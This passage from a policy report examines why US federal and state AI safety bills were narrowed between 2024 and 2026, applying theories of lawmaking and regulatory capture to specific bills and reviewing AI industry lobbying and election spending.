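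The July bill's override would last longer, however. The June draft would have returned power to the states after three years, while the July bill has no end date. If the federal rules turn out to be too weak, a permanent override would prevent states from responding with stricter rules on the same subjects.

### December 2026 and the change of control

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act and the Science Committee's ten bills will lapse on January 3 unless Congress enacts them first. Their sponsors could file them again, but different leaders would decide which ones get a markup or a floor vote. Cantwell would be in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so Cruz would have less control over its agenda. Most bills would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto them.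 In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

In December, the annual defense bill was the main remaining vehicle for AI legislation. According to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), Congress was still considering on December 3 whether to use that bill to tighten limits on AI chip exports. Such controls restrict who can buy the chips, but they would not require an American developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident or hire an auditor.

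The state laws will stay in force unless Congress acts in its last weeks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, and the federal bills that would override it expire two days later.

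## What research on legislatures says about why bills narrow

Legislators narrowed many AI bills between 2023 and 2026, usually without publishing a reason. Political scientists have several theories of lawmaking that would explain this narrowing even if no company asked for it. Two bills that the Senate Commerce Committee approved on July 31, 2024 are good tests of these theories because both gained provisions as well as losing them. The TEST AI Act narrowed from trustworthy AI in general to the cybersecurity of systems that agencies use, but gained rules on visitors to national laboratories. S. 3312, which would have put duties on companies, lost its reference to harmful bias but gained stronger enforcement.

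### How few bills get attention

In *Issues and Institutions*, Krutz (2005) studied winnowing, the process before any floor debate by which Congress selects the few bills that committees will work on. Members have too little time to weigh every proposal, so Krutz theorizes that they rely on cues about which ones deserve attention. He examined every bill introduced in five issue areas in both chambers from 1991 to 1998. A sponsor's seniority and majority-party membership both affected a bill's chances of selection, especially in the House. Sponsors' efforts also helped, but the president's proposals did no better than typical bills.

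Most bills still fail. In the Congress of 2023 to 2025, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members (Volden and Wiseman, 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*). That is roughly one law for every 46 bills, at best. Bills that get past a committee do much better. The table shows what happened to the Senate bills that reached that stage, about 550 per Congress (Volden and Wiseman, 2024, *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*).

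| Fate of the bill | 2017–2019 | 2019–2021 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law on its own | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate but did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

At these rates, it was not unusual for any one of the four AI bills from July 31, 2024 to die. If each had an independent 37% risk of dying in the Senate, all four would die only about 2% of the time. But the risks were not independent, because committees filed all four bills just before the Congress ended.

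Winnowing theory predicts that a bill's chances depend heavily on its sponsor, and that a sponsor who wants a committee's attention will revise the text early. The TEST AI Act fits the prediction about timing, since Senator Luján had his narrower draft ready before the markup. The prediction about sponsors fits less well. Luján belonged to the majority but was in his first Senate term, while Senator Thune, the sponsor of S. 3312, was senior but in the minority. Senator Wyden had both advantages, and his Algorithmic Accountability Act never got a markup. Three bills can't refute a pattern that Krutz found across a much larger number. The more serious problem is that winnowing is a theory of how Congress chooses among bills, so it doesn't explain why a bill's text would favor cybersecurity over bias or gain rules on laboratory visitors.

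### What the sixtieth vote costs

A bill that gets through committee often needs more than a simple majority on the floor. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the pivotal vote is the one needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia give the order of moves in his model. The median legislator, at the middle of the chamber, proposes a bill. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the 60 needed to end a filibuster, decides whether to let it proceed. The president then signs or vetoes it, and after a veto, the legislator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority decides whether to override. Each of them compares the bill with the status quo, the policy that stays in force if the bill fails.

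An invented example shows how much a sponsor may have to concede. Federal rules for AI companies fall on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a license for every model), and existing law stands at 20. Of the 100 senators, the one most enthusiastic about regulation wants 99, the next wants 98, and so on down to 0. Each senator supports the bill unless existing law is closer to what they want.

Suppose existing law is at 20 on a scale of strictness and a sponsor introduces a bill at 70. Senators who want 45 or more, the midpoint between the two, vote yes, which gives the bill 55 of the 60 votes it needs. The sixtieth senator wants 40. She votes no because the bill is 30 points from her position and existing law is only 20 points away. She would accept a bill no stricter than 60, which is also 20 points away. In general, a senator who wants *x* when existing law is at *q* will accept a stricter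 bill only up to 2*x* − *q*. The sponsor must weaken the bill by ten points to gain the last five votes. If the president threatened a veto, the sponsor would need the sixty-seventh senator, who wants 33 and would accept a bill no stricter than 46. The bill would also need two-thirds of the House.

The limit depends heavily on how strict the law already is.

| Existing law | Strictest bill that gets 60 votes |
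|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 35 | 45 |
| 40 to 59 | None |

When an existing policy falls between positions 40 and 59, at least 41 senators oppose moving it in either direction. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives family leave as an example and concludes that moderate policies are hard to change.

A sponsor can therefore change the law most where it is weakest. In 2024 federal law put almost no direct duties on AI developers, so S. 3312 belonged near the top of the table. If senators' views had been spread as evenly as in the example, its sponsors would have had little need to narrow it. They did narrow it, so either many senators wanted almost no regulation or something other than the need for a sixtieth vote shaped the text. The TEST AI Act fits the prediction better. NIST already had permission to build testbeds,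 so existing law was partway along the scale, and the reported bill required only a little more.

The model also predicts that changes will bring a bill closer to the pivotal senator. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2024, so they needed at least nine Republicans to reach the 60 votes for cloture. Dropping commercial oversight from the TEST AI Act and adding rules on foreign visitors to laboratories could have made the bill more attractive to those Republicans. But the sponsors could also have moved toward the pivotal senator by keeping the original subject and ordering fewer tests, and a model with only one scale can't explain why they changed the subject instead.

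S. 3312 is harder to explain because the same substitute excused more companies from reporting and gave the Commerce Department power to investigate. The sponsors may have traded one change for the other, but a single scale from weak to strong can't represent that trade. I also found no sign that the changes won many votes, since the committee used a voice vote, Senator Cruz remained critical, and the bill never reached the floor.

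The best direct evidence for the theory comes from a study by Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, summarized in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*. They used cosponsors, recorded votes and interest groups' positions to estimate where 1,007 bills from 2007 to 2017 stood relative to existing policy. Groups often take positions before any vote, so the study could include bills that died in committee. Moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones, and effective lawmakers proposed bills closer to the median than they would have liked. But the study compared different bills, so it doesn't show that moderating a particular bill would help it advance.

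Senator Peters's record fits this pattern. He introduced 152 bills in the 2023–2025 Congress, and 15 became law. According to Volden and Wiseman, all 15 had a Republican cosponsor, apart from those naming post offices. But his PREPARED for AI Act also had one, and it expired on the Senate calendar without a floor vote.

Filibusters can shape a bill without appearing in the voting record. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* explains that floor time became so scarce that senators would rather give in to a threatened filibuster than make the objector carry it out. A sponsor who expects a threat may therefore narrow a bill before anyone makes one. This makes filibuster threats a plausible explanation for why AI safety bills narrow, but one that is hard to disprove.

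Legislators have to bargain even without the filibuster. The backers of the 2025 ban on state AI laws needed only a simple majority and still had to weaken it in search of votes.

### Committees as experts, gatekeepers and advocates

Winnowing and pivotal politics explain little of what happens inside a committee. In *Congressional Committees*, Evans (2011) divides the leading theories of committees into informational, partisan and distributive ones.

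The informational theory, which Krehbiel also developed, treats committees as a source of expertise. Most members don't know how a bill would work in practice, so the chamber benefits if some specialize. Curry's *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* (2019) supports this view with interviews of congressional staff and an analysis of House floor amendments from 2005 to 2008. Curry found that committees' power comes mainly from specialized knowledge rather than procedure.

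If expertise drives the changes, a committee's text should work better than the one it replaces. The committee's version of the TEST AI Act improved on the original in part, by defining red-teaming and requiring metrics and evaluations. An expert might also have advised NIST to begin with agency systems, which the government can inspect without a company's permission. But the reported text contained a cross-reference to the wrong subsection and would have left NIST with no specific power to build testbeds once the pilot expired. The committee's version of S. 3312 defined significant risk more sensibly, but its test for rights violations would have discouraged companies from reporting.

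In Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's cartel theory, committees are mainly gatekeepers for the majority party. Its leaders and committee chairs keep bills off the agenda if most of the party's members oppose them. Changes made in committee should therefore favor the majority, which in the Senate in July 2024 was Democratic. The stronger enforcement in S. 3312 fits this prediction, but the loss of language on harmful bias from both bills doesn't, because Democrats had been the main advocates of rules on algorithmic discrimination. The theory suits the House better than the Senate, where a bare majority has much less control over the floor. Even in the House, it doesn't easily explain why leaders had not, by September 2026, held votes on the AI bills that committees had approved almost unanimously that year, since those bills didn't divide the majority.

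According to the distributive theory, members seek seats on committees that matter to their constituents so they can secure benefits for voters at home, and the rest of the chamber defers to those committees in return for the same treatment. Evans describes how Kenneth Shepsle studied this using Democratic members' requests for committee seats from 1958 to 1974 and dozens of interviews. Shepsle found that committees with a narrow range of subjects tended to attract members with strong local ties to those subjects, so their views often differed from those of the whole chamber.

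This theory predicts that benefits for the sponsors' states will survive when other provisions don't. It explains the Energy Department's lasting role in the TEST AI Act better than rival theories do, since most of the sponsors represented states with national laboratories. It doesn't explain the turn to cybersecurity, because the laboratories could also have done the broader testing. It also explains little about S. 3312, which had few local benefits.

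Committees may also have less influence than these theories assume. Evans notes that committees tend to lose autonomy to party leaders as the parties grow further apart ideologically, although most important legislative decisions are still made at the committee stage. House committee chairs in the 2023–2025 Congress sponsored an average of 1.05 bills each that became law, the lowest average in Volden and Wiseman's data, which begin in 1973.

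### Jurisdiction, deadlines and cost

Each committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and a bill that also covers another committee's subjects may need that committee's consent. Krutz and Cullison studied House bills from 1991 to 1998 and found that those sent to more than one committee were more likely to get some attention but less likely to pass in committee or on the floor. A sponsor therefore has reason to cut the subjects that would bring in a second committee. The Senate usually sends a bill to only one committee, which weakens this incentive, but senators still guard their committees' jurisdiction.

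The theory of committee jurisdiction predicts that a bill will drift toward subjects its own committee controls. The TEST AI Act moved away from them, and the theory explains neither its main cut nor its main addition. The bill's committee, Commerce, oversees NIST and much of private industry, but the bill lost its support for oversight of commercial AI. It turned to agencies' own use of AI, the subject of the PREPARED for AI Act, which belonged to a different committee. Its provisions on laboratory visitors resembled a plan from the Intelligence Committee.

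It explains S. 3312 better. The substitute stopped counting hospitals and payment networks as critical infrastructure, and excused companies that followed another regulator's rules on risk. Other committees handle health and banking, so both changes reduced the overlap with those committees. But the bill still covered AI used in decisions about health care and credit, and its new list of infrastructure included energy and water, which also fall mostly to other committees.

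Deadlines should produce late changes, as sponsors drop whatever they can't settle in time. California's SB 53 fits this pattern, because legislators limited its rule on stolen models a week before the Assembly's final vote. But Luján narrowed the TEST AI Act five months before the Congress ended, and its provisions on AI did not change again. The deadline helps explain why that bill died, but not why it narrowed. The same is true of S. 3312, whose committee approved the substitute at the same July meeting.

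If cost explains why bills narrow, sponsors should cut expensive provisions first. That could explain some of the cuts to the TEST AI Act, but not additions such as screening laboratory visitors, which takes staff. The investigations that the committee added to S. 3312 also take staff. The PREPARED for AI Act fits this explanation poorly too, because its sponsors kept the two pilot programs that accounted for about 90% of its estimated cost.

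### Bills that become law inside other bills

Text from a bill that fails can reappear in another bill. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) developed a way to measure how often text moves between bills. They collected 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in 2009 and 2010 and divided them into 119,704 distinct sections. They then discarded pairs of sections with little wording in common, which reduced the number of pairs to compare from 7.2 billion to 1.6 million.

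The researchers then used an algorithm designed to compare genetic sequences. It starts from a run of ten matching words and works outward, adding two points for each matching character and subtracting points for differences and gaps. They treated a score above 1,046, equivalent to at least 523 matching characters, as a sign that two sections shared a policy idea. To check this, three readers classified 3,400 matches by hand. The method found about 97% of the shared ideas, but about a third of the matches it flagged were false, mostly because they contained standard legal language. The researchers improved their filter for such language before producing their main results.

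Their main case was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The bill that became the act began as a six-page measure on mortgages for military personnel, but the Senate replaced its text with 906 pages on health care. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored almost a quarter of the 204 bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

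One of the matches came from a bill by Senator Jeff Merkley that never left committee. The bill would have required employers to give nursing mothers break time and to "make reasonable efforts" to provide a private place. The final law strengthened the second duty by requiring employers to provide the place.

In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) used text matching on two decades of laws to count "hitchhikers", whole bills that Congress enacted inside other bills. About half of the bills that became law were hitchhikers, according to the researchers' LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one success, and many of the additional members belonged to the minority party. The true share of hitchhikers is probably higher, because the study left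 out bills enacted only in part and text that Congress passed in a later two-year term.

*Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a newer study by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues covering 30 years, found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Representative Don Bacon, for example, introduced 59 bills in the 2023–2025 Congress. None became law on its own, but 11 were largely enacted inside other bills, including six in one defense authorization. By contrast, of the Senate bills that got past committee in 2021 to 2023, 29% became law on their own and 18% inside other bills. The two results could both be true if many of the bills enacted inside others never get past committee themselves.

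A sponsor who hopes to pass a proposal as part of the defense authorization bill has a reason to write about security and government agencies. This comes closest, among explanations based on ordinary lawmaking, to explaining the subjects that the TEST AI Act turned to. It could also explain the rules on laboratory visitors. Congress enacted most of Senator Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act, which deals with verifying the origin of digital media, in the defense authorization for fiscal year 2024.

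This account has several problems. No document shows that Luján planned to use the defense bill. An earlier defense authorization had carried the National AI Initiative Act, which promoted trustworthy AI in both the public and private sectors, so a sponsor did not have to drop that subject to attach a bill. The explanation also fails for S. 3312, because its new powers to investigate private companies made it less suitable for attaching to a defense bill.

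Text matching can mislead when applied to bills like these. Since 2021, the Center for Effective Lawmaking has given sponsors credit when another member's law includes a substantial portion of their bill's language. The TEST AI Act's rules on laboratory visitors closely resemble part of the defense law that Congress enacted in December 2024, but that part came from a different bill, so a text-matching program might wrongly count the act as a partial success. Replacing "shall" with "may" also turns a duty into an option but barely changes the similarity score, so a match doesn't show that a provision kept its legal force.

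A match also doesn't show who wanted the text. Wilkerson and colleagues warn that their method can't establish causes, and Jeremy Gelman reached a similar limit when he studied seven landmark laws for *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*. Tracing who wanted a provision is even harder in large packages. The 2025 budget bill included a new tax on wind and solar projects for 72 hours, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Legislative sausage making is not for everyone* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear who had tried to add it.

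## What research on regulatory capture can and cannot show about these bills

Theories of ordinary lawmaking explain why sponsors compromise, but often not which provisions they give up. Regulatory capture theory holds that legislators drop the provisions the regulated industry dislikes, but this is hard to prove from a bill's text alone.

### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. Limits on new competitors can be worth more than subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share.

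Stigler's main example was trucking. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to compete with railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so didn't compete with trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found that limits tended to be looser where farms had more trucks and roads were better. They also tended to be looser where the average rail journey was longer, because trucks competed with railroads mainly on short trips.

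The Texas and Louisiana rules are good evidence of railroad influence because it is hard to see what other purpose they served. The comparison across states is weaker evidence because states with long rail journeys may have differed in other ways that made heavy trucks more acceptable.

The theory also has to explain why voters put up with such rules. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese notes that most voters have little reason to study a policy proposal, while a company with a lot at stake has good reason to organize. But this advantage doesn't mean industry always wins. A retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication on business and politics, lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

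The Harvard professors Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to Stigler's method. He told researchers to work out a law's real purpose from its effects. But almost every rule makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

- a statement of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
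- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action by the industry that aimed at the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

A motive alone is not enough to show regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently more common. Their definition also requires regulation to move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so a single amendment can be at most one instance of a pattern.

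They distinguish weak from strong capture by how much harm it does. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules or make them less costly to themselves. Most complaints about narrowed AI bills are about this kind of capture, whereas Stigler worried more about rules that keep out competitors.

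Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by a legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can remove legislators. That argument is weaker for many of the AI bills, since voters can't easily punish a senator for weakening a bill if the committee adopted the change by voice vote.

The public interest is also harder to define for a bill than for an agency. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests treating an agency as captured if industry has pushed it away from what the law intended. That test is hard to apply to a bill, because legislators are still deciding what the law should be. The introduced text is a poor substitute, since it shows only what the sponsors wanted, or were willing to file. Any verdict therefore depends partly on a value judgment, which is why, according to *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, scholars have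 failed to find an objective way to identify capture.

### Two studies of influence on AI policy

For the most relevant study of US policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each of 17 interviews, they presented a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

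| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape research through money, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release it selectively |
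| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to technical experts and well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships |

Agenda-setting is hard to detect by comparing versions of a bill. Suppose that before a senator files a bill, a company persuades her that audits are impractical. The introduced version has no audit requirement for a committee to remove, so the comparison shows no narrowing. This method can therefore miss industry influence, and it can also make ordinary bargaining look like industry influence.

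Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than to rules that keep out competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want laws that match what they already do, so they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This could describe SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which require safety frameworks that most large developers had already published. But a legislator who just wanted a workable law might also start with existing practice.

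The researchers did not choose their experts at random, and they asked about influence in general rather than tracing changes to particular bills. The interviews also took place before the July 2024 markups. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they did not share one idea of the public interest. Most did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about its influence.

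In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying to exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common argument in the articles for leaving companies alone was that regulation stifles innovation.

The researchers counted reports of conduct that might lead to capture, and they say the study doesn't measure how much capture there was or what caused it. For example, an article reporting that a minister repeated a company's argument could count as an instance even if no law changed.

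The results also depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from a more systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Applying the categories also took a lot of judgment. Two people labeled each article separately, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

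The study's Reuters articles came from periods around the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act and international summits in Britain, South Korea and France. None of those periods includes the July 2024 markups, the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 or the rewriting of the RAISE Act, so the study is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence about these bills.

### What lobbying achieves

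Research on lobbying in general gives mixed support to the idea that money buys policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues over about four years. Policy did not change on most of them. The side with more money had only a small advantage, while the side defending existing policy usually won. Money may still matter, because existing policy may already reflect the past influence of wealthy groups.

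The finding suggests that companies often had little need to rewrite federal AI bills, because those that opposed new federal duties could get what they wanted if a bill died. Companies had more reason to ask for specific changes to state bills with a good chance of passing, such as SB 1047.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political information and staff work. This help lets allies do more without changing their minds.

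A trade association might draft twenty amendments for a senator who already dislikes regulation but whose staff had no time to write them. If one passes, the association has helped change the law without persuading anyone, which matters for judging intent and causation. The same reasoning can apply to help for stronger rules, such as the technical assistance Anthropic gave on SB 53.

### Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

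AI companies greatly increased their federal lobbying in 2026. The first four rows of the table come from a Financial Times analysis of public filings, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The Meta figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
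| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Highest in Big Tech that quarter |

OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million on lobbying between April and June, a record, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another jump in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

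These totals include lobbying on every subject, and the filings don't break down spending by subject, so much of Google's or Meta's spending may have nothing to do with AI safety. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, gives an example from late 2024, when Microsoft paid one firm $60,000. The filing lists AI alongside cloud computing, privacy, supply chains, government surveillance and other subjects, but it doesn't show which of these the lobbyists emphasized or which legislators and staff they met.

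Companies and investors put far more money into elections. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The center campaigns for tighter rules on political money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

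The industry spent this money on opposing sides. The two largest networks were Leading the Future, whose main backers included an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, and Public First, which supports AI regulation. Together they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and lost his bid for Congress in June.

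Most of the Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs lost in the general election, including the candidate in the PACs' biggest race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

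These losses show that the money did not reliably win elections, but it could still influence legislators. A state senator who saw groups spend millions against Bores might avoid sponsoring a similar bill, even if Bores would have lost anyway. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political retaliation as one way capture can happen.

Nearly all of this election spending came too late to explain changes made in 2024 and 2025, but threats to spend came earlier. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

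### Four changes under the Carpenter and Moss test

The table shows the test applied to two federal and two state changes. The first column of evidence covers the shift in policy, and the second covers action by industry.

| Change | Shift in the text | Public evidence of industry action | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act substitute, July 2024 | Fewer harms to test for; no support for oversight of commercial AI | None | A company's request, or the sponsors' reasons |
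| Cruz amendment on "equitable" AI, July 2024 | Ban on agencies encouraging checks for unequal outcomes | None | A company's request, and a clear benefit to companies |
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Weaker penalties before harm; no dedicated regulator | Anthropic's letter and the Chamber of Commerce's objections | Proof that the requests caused the changes, and of intent to put private interests first |
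| RAISE Act rewrite, agreed December 2025 | No ban on unsafe releases; fines cut by 90% | Indirect: companies took part in talks on the California law it draws on | Evidence of what companies asked the governor for |

#### The TEST AI Act substitute

Someone could claim capture on the view that the public benefits when government tests AI for all common failures, including bias and ordinary errors. By that standard, the substitute moved away from the public interest. Someone else could reasonably reply that a small agency with little money would do a few security tests well but a broad range badly.

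The benefit to industry was small, since neither version bound companies. The third part of the test is not met, because there is no public evidence that a company sought the change. Emails between companies and the sponsors' staff, or early drafts that show who proposed the new wording, could change that.

#### The Cruz amendment

If the public benefits when companies check early whether their AI systems disadvantage some groups, a ban on encouraging such checks moved policy away from the public interest. Senator Cruz and his supporters would reject that premise because they saw "equity" guidance as a way for the government to impose its political views.

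It is less clear that the amendment helped companies. They could already ignore voluntary advice and would still have had to obey discrimination law. An employer trying to avoid a lawsuit might have preferred to have the guidance. Some companies might have gained from lower public expectations, but that is only a possible motive.

Partisan disagreement over race and sex explains Cruz's amendment better than industry capture does. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill before he amended it, and he was accusing large technology companies of capturing the government. The public record does not show what, if anything, companies asked him to do.

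#### The August amendments to SB 1047

This case comes closest to passing. It is defensible to say that the public interest lies in letting the state fine a developer for skipping a safety test, even if nobody has been hurt, because no company could pay for a large catastrophe. The amendments mostly removed that power, which reduced companies' legal risk. Anthropic's letter is also written evidence of what a company wanted, which the other three cases lack.

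The first gap is causation. An outcome that matches an industry's wishes may have other explanations, as the summary of *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, notes. Here, others besides Anthropic also wanted the changes.

When an amendment matches a company's request, the match can be weak evidence that the request caused the amendment. Suppose, as an invented example, that you initially put the chance of influence at 50%. If the request did cause the amendment, there is a 90% chance that the two will match. If it didn't, there is still a 60% chance, because other groups wanted the same thing. Seeing a match then raises the probability of influence only to 60%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If nobody else had wanted the change and the chance of a coincidental match were 10%, the probability would rise to 90%. A match is therefore much better evidence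 when the request was unusual or the amendment copied its wording than when many groups wanted the same change.

The second gap is evidence of intent. Anthropic had a financial interest in lighter rules, but it argued that its changes would make the bill better at preventing catastrophes. The final bill limited fines more than Anthropic had proposed, so Anthropic's letter doesn't fully explain the most important cut. Other companies may have pushed for tighter limits on fines, or Wiener may have gone further to win votes.

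The amendments at least show that industry views shaped the debate, but not that Anthropic knowingly pushed the bill away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture.

#### The RAISE Act rewrite

The RAISE Act's policy clearly shifted, but there is less evidence about who caused the shift. The chapter amendment removed the ban on unsafe releases, which moved the law away from the public interest if the public needs the state to be able to stop such releases. But the amendment also added a new state office and a faster deadline for reporting some emergencies, so it did not favor industry in every respect.

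Governor Hochul apparently wanted to match California's law, so any influence companies had on that law may have reached New York through the borrowed text. Showing this would require tracing specific terms to company requests in California, but Wiener's staff could not say who had asked for particular edits. Messages between the governor's office and companies from the second half of 2025 would be more direct evidence.

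Bores's defeat doesn't fill this gap. The groups that spent money on his race mainly wanted to influence who went to Congress, and he lost after Hochul had signed the amendment.

### Expertise, competition and support for stronger rules

Even clear evidence that a company changed a bill wouldn't show whether the change was bad. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need information about technology they don't build. For example, the Chamber of Commerce's criticism of SB 1047 led a committee to remove a confusing exemption, which made the bill stricter.

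Relying on companies for expertise also has a drawback. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than legislators. Companies may give accurate information but leave out facts that would support a stricter rule. A legislature with its own experts can check what companies say and fix a technical defect in a bill without dropping the duty it affects.

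The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, raises a different objection, that safety rules can themselves be a form of capture. It draws on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from the bans because legal sellers had to close. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists, and large companies would be the bootleggers, using costly rules to hold back smaller competitors.

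If, hypothetically, writing a safety framework and paying for an audit cost $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance. A competitor with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4%, forty times as large a share, and might have to raise prices or hire fewer researchers.

The history of the bills gives only limited support to the argument that large AI companies use regulation to burden smaller rivals. Amendments to SB 1047 and SB 53 exempted more small companies from the main duties, and a large company trying to burden them would want the opposite. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study also doubted that regulation would add much of a barrier in a market where training a model can cost a billion dollars. R Street describes strong competition among AI developers, which gives the largest ones a motive to seek protection. But like any claim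 of capture, its argument also needs evidence that companies acted on that motive.

Some companies have also supported rules that their trade associations opposed. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill that requires audits, and Anthropic backed SB 53. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about why companies do this. The companies might believe in the rules, want to look better than a competitor, or hope to turn their existing practices into law. If a law served the public, none of these motives would make it an example of regulatory capture.

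A company's support for one strong bill is weak evidence of what it will ask for next. Anthropic supported Illinois's audits, then circulated a federal draft that would have overridden some state rules on outside evaluation. Someone who looked at only one of these actions could conclude that the company wanted to strengthen oversight or to weaken it, depending on which one they chose.

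## Which safety provisions survived, counted across the bills

Eight of the AI bills changed enough in the legislature to compare provision by provision. Four are the Senate bills of July 2024, all of which died after committee. The others are California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Counting what happened to each kind of provision roughly shows which forms of oversight last, although some of the classifications are judgment calls.

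### How the count works

The table compares each bill's text before and after three stages. The committee stage (C) runs from the first text to the version that left the last committee. Passage (P) runs from that version to the final vote. Signature (S) covers the governor's decision, including New York's chapter amendment.

- **K, kept:** the main duty, the parties it binds and the consequence of a breach all remain, or became stronger.
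- **W, weakened:** only a lesser form remains.
- **R, removed:** nothing remains. This includes provisions that legislators added and cut within one stage.
- **A, added:** the provision appears for the first time.
- **V, vetoed:** the provision reached the governor, who vetoed the bill.

A dash means that no version compared contained such a provision, and "n/c" means that the comparison did not cover it.

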